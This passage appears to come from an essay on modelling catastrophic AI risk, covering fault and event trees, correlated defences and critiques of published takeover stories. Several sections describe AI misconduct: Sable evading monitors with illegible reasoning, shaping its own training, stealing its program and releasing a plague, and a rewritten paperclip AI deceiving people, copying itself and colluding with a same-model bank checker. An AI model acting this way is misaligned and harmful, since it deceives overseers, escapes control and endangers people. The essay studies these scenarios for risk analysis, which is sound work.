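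A branch for society's response could go under the failure of containment. The response fails if nobody notices the danger in time, if those who notice can't or won't act, or if their action doesn't work. An OR gate joins these causes. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that each has an independent 20% chance of occurring. The response then fails with probability

1 − 0.8<sup>3</sup> ≈ 49%

Even if people manage each of the three parts of the response 80% of the time, they manage the whole response only about half the time. Someone who predicts that people will adapt therefore needs evidence that they will manage each part.

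Analysts often combine fault trees with an event tree, which starts from one event and branches forward each time a safeguard holds or fails. The event tree shows the order of events, which a fault tree doesn't show well, and the fault trees show how each safeguard might fail. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends tracing a scenario from its first event to the final harm, including human mistakes and the success or failure of each safeguard.

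Neither method suits gradual disempowerment very well, because there may never be a moment when something breaks. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) considers one that might suit it better, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method. Analysts use it to look for dangers that grow out of ordinary variation in how people work, without any single failure of control. For example, the staff who approve an AI's decisions might spend slightly less time on each one every month. No single month would look like an accident, but after two years they might be approving everything.

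### Five published accounts compared

In the middle of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares tell the story of an AI called Sable, which SuperSummary's study guide summarises. A company called Galvanic runs Sable overnight on 200,000 processors to work on hard mathematical problems. Sable begins to reason in a form the company's monitors can't read, and it plants patterns of thought that the next round of training will reinforce. Businesses then install copies of Sable, which start to cooperate. Sable steals its own program, earns and swindles money, and sabotages rival AI projects.

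Sable still needs people, so it designs a virus that lets it choose whom to save. The infected develop up to 12 kinds of cancer about a month after a mild illness. People put every suitable processor in the world to work on personalised cures, but the processors run Sable-mini, a smaller model that Sable has secretly replaced with its own design. A tenth of the world's population dies within six months, and robots take over their jobs. Sable eventually learns to redesign itself, becomes superintelligent and uses the planet as raw material.

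People in this story adapt quickly, but they depend on the attacker to do it. But Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, finds the rest of the world implausibly passive. Galvanic does no real safety testing, there are no meaningful regulations, and intelligence agencies blame Sable's cyberattacks on human hackers. Nobody suspects that an AI caused the plague. Kraus also points out that people could have made each obstacle Sable overcomes harder, for instance by guarding the program or the biological laboratories better.

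Events in 2026 support part of this objection. By early December, Anthropic had published investigations of its models' break-ins, and a British government institute had tested how well new models could take over networks. People were paying much more attention than they do in the story, although being able to test a model doesn't mean being able to stop it.

Critch and Tsimerman offer several stories instead of one, and classify each by who intended the killing of all or almost all humans: nobody, a state, an institution, an individual or small group, or an AI. In their story about states, armies program drones to retaliate whenever an enemy crosses a certain line. Each retaliation crosses another line, and leaders who want to stop look weak to their citizens. In the story about institutions, employees of robotics companies become more loyal to their employers than to their countries. As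 governments attack the companies, one company releases a disease and keeps the vaccine for its staff, hoping to bargain for their safety.

These stories expose a weakness in Fuller's optimism. The drones and the disease are both inventive responses to a threat, and they cause the catastrophe. Anyone designing a scenario that includes adaptation therefore has to ask what each group is adapting to and how its response affects everyone else. Critch and Tsimerman deliberately propose no solutions, so their stories can't show how likely people would be to avoid these outcomes.

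Sienicki and Sienicki's failure-mode analysis, published in October 2026, lists six barriers that might have to fail before an autonomous AI caused an existential catastrophe, rather than telling a story about one. Developers would have to fail to align the system, evaluate it properly and contain it. Those responsible for governing AI would have to let it operate anyway, others would have to fail to intervene, and the survivors would have to fail to preserve or recover what mattered. The order can vary, and some disasters bypass a barrier. For example, an AI that helps a terrorist may be following its instructions perfectly.

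Sienicki and Sienicki take seriously the objection that institutions will adapt, as they did in aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, where safeguards improved over time. They reply that this history shows safeguards can improve, but it doesn't show that the improvements will be sufficient or arrive in time for a particular AI system.

| Account | Who acts | How others respond | Hybrids | How it ends |
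|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | A misaligned AI, rival companies and governments | They slow down in one ending, and trust the AI in the other | Companies and governments that rely on AI to make decisions | Survival or extinction |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | One AI, its copies, and people it pays or deceives | They fight the plague with the AI that caused it | People who work for the AI, often unknowingly | Extinction |
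| Critch and Tsimerman | States, institutions, individuals, an AI, or nobody on purpose | They protest, rearm or fight back | Politicians who follow AI advice, companies with robot armies | Death of all or almost all people |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Firms, governments and consumers who use AI | Competition discourages them from holding back | Institutions that gradually stop needing people | Permanent disempowerment |
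| Sienicki and Sienicki | An AI, its users, or careless or competing organisations | They maintain barriers, which may hold or fail | Institutions that delegate decisions to AI | Recovery, extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment |

The hybrids here are mostly institutions, and hardly ever the cyborgs Fuller asked about. That seems reasonable, since present implants add little to a healthy person's abilities. Shared dependence on AI matters more, because it turns the response to Sable's plague into a trap and leads the American government in AI 2027 to trust the wrong system.

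### When several defences share one flaw

Suppose that three defences stand between an AI and a catastrophe, and that each fails 30% of the time. These figures, like the others in this example, are invented. If the failures are independent, all three fail together with probability

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7%

But if all three defences rely on the same AI and fail only because of a flaw in it, they fail together 30% of the time, so the second and third add no protection.

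Real cases probably lie between these extremes. Let *s* be the probability of a shared flaw that defeats all three. When there is no such flaw, let each defence fail independently with probability *r*. Then

P(all three fail) = *s* + (1 − *s*)*r*<sup>3</sup>

For each defence to fail 30% of the time overall, *r* must equal (0.3 − *s*)/(1 − *s*).

| Probability of the shared flaw (*s*) | Probability that all three defences fail |
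|---|---|
| 0% | 2.7% |
| 5% | 6.7% |
| 10% | 11.0% |
| 20% | 20.2% |
| 30% | 30.0% |

Even a 5% chance of a shared flaw more than doubles the risk. If the chance is 10%, adding a fourth defence of the same kind lowers the total risk only from 11.0% to 10.2%. Replacing one of the original three with a defence that fails half the time, but doesn't share the flaw, lowers it to 7.2%. A mediocre safeguard can therefore be worth more than a good one if it works differently from the existing defences. For instance, a clerk with paper records will miss a lot, but a fault in the AI won't cause those mistakes.

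Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make the same point about methods for aligning AI. If ten methods each failed 10% of the time, they would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if their failures coincided perfectly. Dung and Mai compared seven methods against seven conditions that might make them fail. Three methods that take few resources to use with current systems shared almost all their weaknesses. Two of these train an AI on ratings of its answers, one using ratings from people and the other using ratings from a second AI. Six of the seven methods could fail if a system learned to behave well in training but acted dangerously in new situations. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on argument more than experiment.

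Using AI from different companies may not remove the problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions whose answers were already known. The models tended to be wrong in the same direction on the same questions, possibly because they were trained on much of the same text. Their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

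That doesn't mean the models would share a hidden goal. Some events surprise everyone, so even unrelated forecasters would make some of the same mistakes. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that conclusions about whether models agree too much can change drastically with how much agreement one expects, so a scenario writer should try several values of *s*. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) suggests Bayesian networks for dependent events. These diagrams record how one event changes the probability of others, so they can represent a single flaw that affects several defences at once.

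### The paperclip story rewritten

The following version keeps the misaligned machine and adds what the original leaves out.

An office supply company puts an AI system in charge of purchasing, production and sales. Training has left the system with the unintended goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The same underlying model checks payments at the company's bank, watches for intruders at the local power company, and helps a safety regulator decide which factories to inspect.

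The system starts renting computers under false names and storing copies of itself on them. It needs 90 days to gather enough copies, money and protection to become unstoppable. It hires several hundred people through front companies, and they don't know who they work for. The factory manager notices that the steel orders make no sense, but she signs them because her bonus depends on output. The AI that checks payments at the bank has the same hidden goal as the system and lets its payments through.

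On day 45, a clerk compares the orders with paper delivery notes and reports that most of the steel never arrived at the factory. Officials take 20 days to agree on what to do, and engineers take another 15 to find the rented computers and disconnect them. They finish on day 80, ten days before it would have been too late.

The ending depends on a simple condition:

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time the system needs to secure control

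If the company had left the clerk's job to the shared AI, nobody might have noticed until steel ran short on day 75. The same officials and engineers would then have finished on day 110, and the system would have won by 20 days.

Nobody would know these times in advance, so the scenario also needs probabilities. Suppose the bank, the power company and the regulator each have a 30% chance of failing to stop the system. If all three fail, there is a 20% chance that robots can already do all the work the system needs, in which case everyone dies. Otherwise it still needs human workers, who have a 50% chance of regaining control by refusing to work. If they succeed, the disaster is severe but recoverable. If they fail, humanity is permanently disempowered.

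| Outcome | Three independent defences | Three defences with the same fatal flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Defences stop the system | 97.3% | 70% |
| Disaster, then recovery | 1.1% | 12% |
| Permanent disempowerment | 1.1% | 12% |
| Extinction | 0.5% | 6% |
| Existential catastrophe (the last two outcomes) | 1.6% | 18% |

The probabilities are invented, but the comparison changes several conclusions that a reader might draw from the original. An existential catastrophe is about 11 times as likely when the defences share a flaw, even though the machine has the same goal in both columns. Aligning the machine is no longer the only solution, though it would still be the most complete one because it would prevent the whole scenario.

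Making the defences independent also helps more than some other improvements. In the last column, it lowers the risk of existential catastrophe from 18% to 1.6%. Reducing the failure rate of the shared AI from 30% to 20% would lower the risk only to 12%, and raising the workers' chance of regaining control from 50% to 90% would lower it only to 8.4%.

Including human participants in the scenario also changes the advice drawn from it. The original story suggests work for engineers and programmers, while this version also gives the company reasons to change the manager's bonus and protect the clerk from dismissal. A planner who counted only extinctions would miss two thirds of the existential catastrophes in the table.

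A fast takeoff by a system that doesn't need people would still end much as Bostrom and Yudkowsky described. If the system needed 20 days instead of 90, the clerk's report would come far too late, and if robots could already do everything, the workers could not bargain.

Sienicki and Sienicki warn against judging safety only by how often people recover. In the last column of the table, people recover from 12 of every 30 disasters, or 40%. A new safeguard that prevented ten of those 12 would leave 20 disasters, and people would recover from only two of them. The recovery rate would fall to 10% even though no one would be worse off.

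### What added detail costs

Every detail added to a scenario makes that exact scenario less likely. If a story needs ten things to happen, and each has a 90% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has a probability of

0.9<sup>10</sup> ≈ 35%

Readers often have the opposite impression, because details help them picture the events. The conjunction fallacy is the error of judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would break off relations. The second group gave higher estimates on average, although the combination it judged was less likely.

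The rewritten paperclip story has this problem more than the original does. Its clerk, bonus and delivery notes make it easier to believe, but events are very unlikely to unfold in exactly that way. Multiplying the probabilities of one story's steps can also make the ending seem less likely than it is, because many different stories can lead to the same ending. If ten incompatible stories each have a 2% chance, there is a 20% chance that one of them happens.

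Yudkowsky and Soares defend Sable's story by presenting only its ending as a prediction. They compare the rest to a game against the chess program Stockfish, where a beginner can't predict the program's moves but can safely predict that it will win. This avoids the conjunction fallacy, but the story then can't count as evidence for the ending. People expect Stockfish to win because they have seen it win many games under fixed rules, and nobody has that kind of record for a conflict with a superintelligence.

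Writers also choose some scenarios because they make good reading, which Bostrom calls the "good-story bias". Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, quote his warning that people may come to consider the boring scenario "too far-fetched to be worth taking seriously". The clerk's role is suspect for this reason, because a lone employee who sees what the machines missed makes a satisfying plot. A committee that argues about the delivery notes until day 95 would be duller and perhaps more realistic.

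Scenario writers who want to be accurate still have to consider what readers will believe. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they chose an especially slow and comprehensible scenario. They could have had Galvanic tell Sable to improve itself as much as possible, but they thought a faster story would "feel less plausible". Their choice may have weakened their case, because the slower pace gave critics such as Kraus more opportunities to ask why nobody intervened.

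A scenario in which people adapt can also make readers complacent. Officials who read that a clerk averted a catastrophe may conclude that no more preparation is needed, much as some critics of civil defence feared that shelters would make nuclear war seem survivable. Liu and colleagues warn that a narrow remedy for one hazard can give policymakers a "false sense of security", and a happy ending could do the same. Politicians might also adopt the cheapest measure in a scenario to show that they are acting, and ignore the expensive ones.

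Writers can reduce this danger by showing the time and effort that adaptation takes. The scenario would name who notices the problem, who has the authority to act, how long each step takes and what evidence supports that figure. If the regulator has never disconnected a system in less than 60 days, the scenario should not assume it can do so in 15. Each scenario could also include a version in which the response comes too late, so that readers can see how little time there was to spare.

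### Testing a scenario

Role-playing exercises can reveal whether a plot depends on people behaving conveniently. One participant might play the head of an AI company, another a president and another the AI, while a referee decides the results of their actions. Kokotajlo and his colleagues held about 25 such exercises while developing AI 2027. Players can surprise a scenario's writer by sharing information, breaking a promise or refusing to cooperate, and they show how long a group takes to agree when its members want different things.

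The exercises can't show how probable an outcome is. If eight groups out of ten lose control of the AI, that may reflect the referee's beliefs about what AI can do. Players also know they are in an AI crisis exercise, so they may become suspicious much sooner than real officials would. Organisers could partly correct for this by making the AI harmless in some sessions without telling the players, and counting false alarms as well as missed warnings.

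Sienicki and Sienicki suggest measuring smaller parts of a scenario. Nobody can run an experiment on extinction, but researchers can measure how often a team detects a particular dangerous behaviour in time to stop it, and how often the team then stops it. A bank could run such a test by sending itself fake suspicious payments. The results would replace some of the guesses in the paperclip example, though they might not hold for a much more capable AI.

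Analysts have made the most progress in quantifying risk where they have past cases to learn from. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* notes that cyberattack modelers can use a standard list of attack methods and decades of records. For catastrophic AI risk more generally, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds few systematic ways to assign probabilities to scenarios or compare their importance. Many analysts express uncertainty by describing several scenarios without estimating how likely each one is.

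AI companies could at least describe their scenarios more exactly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that Meta says it maps the paths by which its AI could lead to catastrophe, and recommends that the company identify the individual steps more precisely, for example with fault trees or event trees. Outsiders could then question a particular step instead of having to accept or reject the whole scenario.

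Who does the questioning also matters. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, call for more varied methods in the study of existential risk and for democratic deliberation about it. People outside the field may know things that AI researchers don't. For instance, a purchasing clerk who read the rewritten story might point out that her company stopped keeping paper delivery notes years ago.
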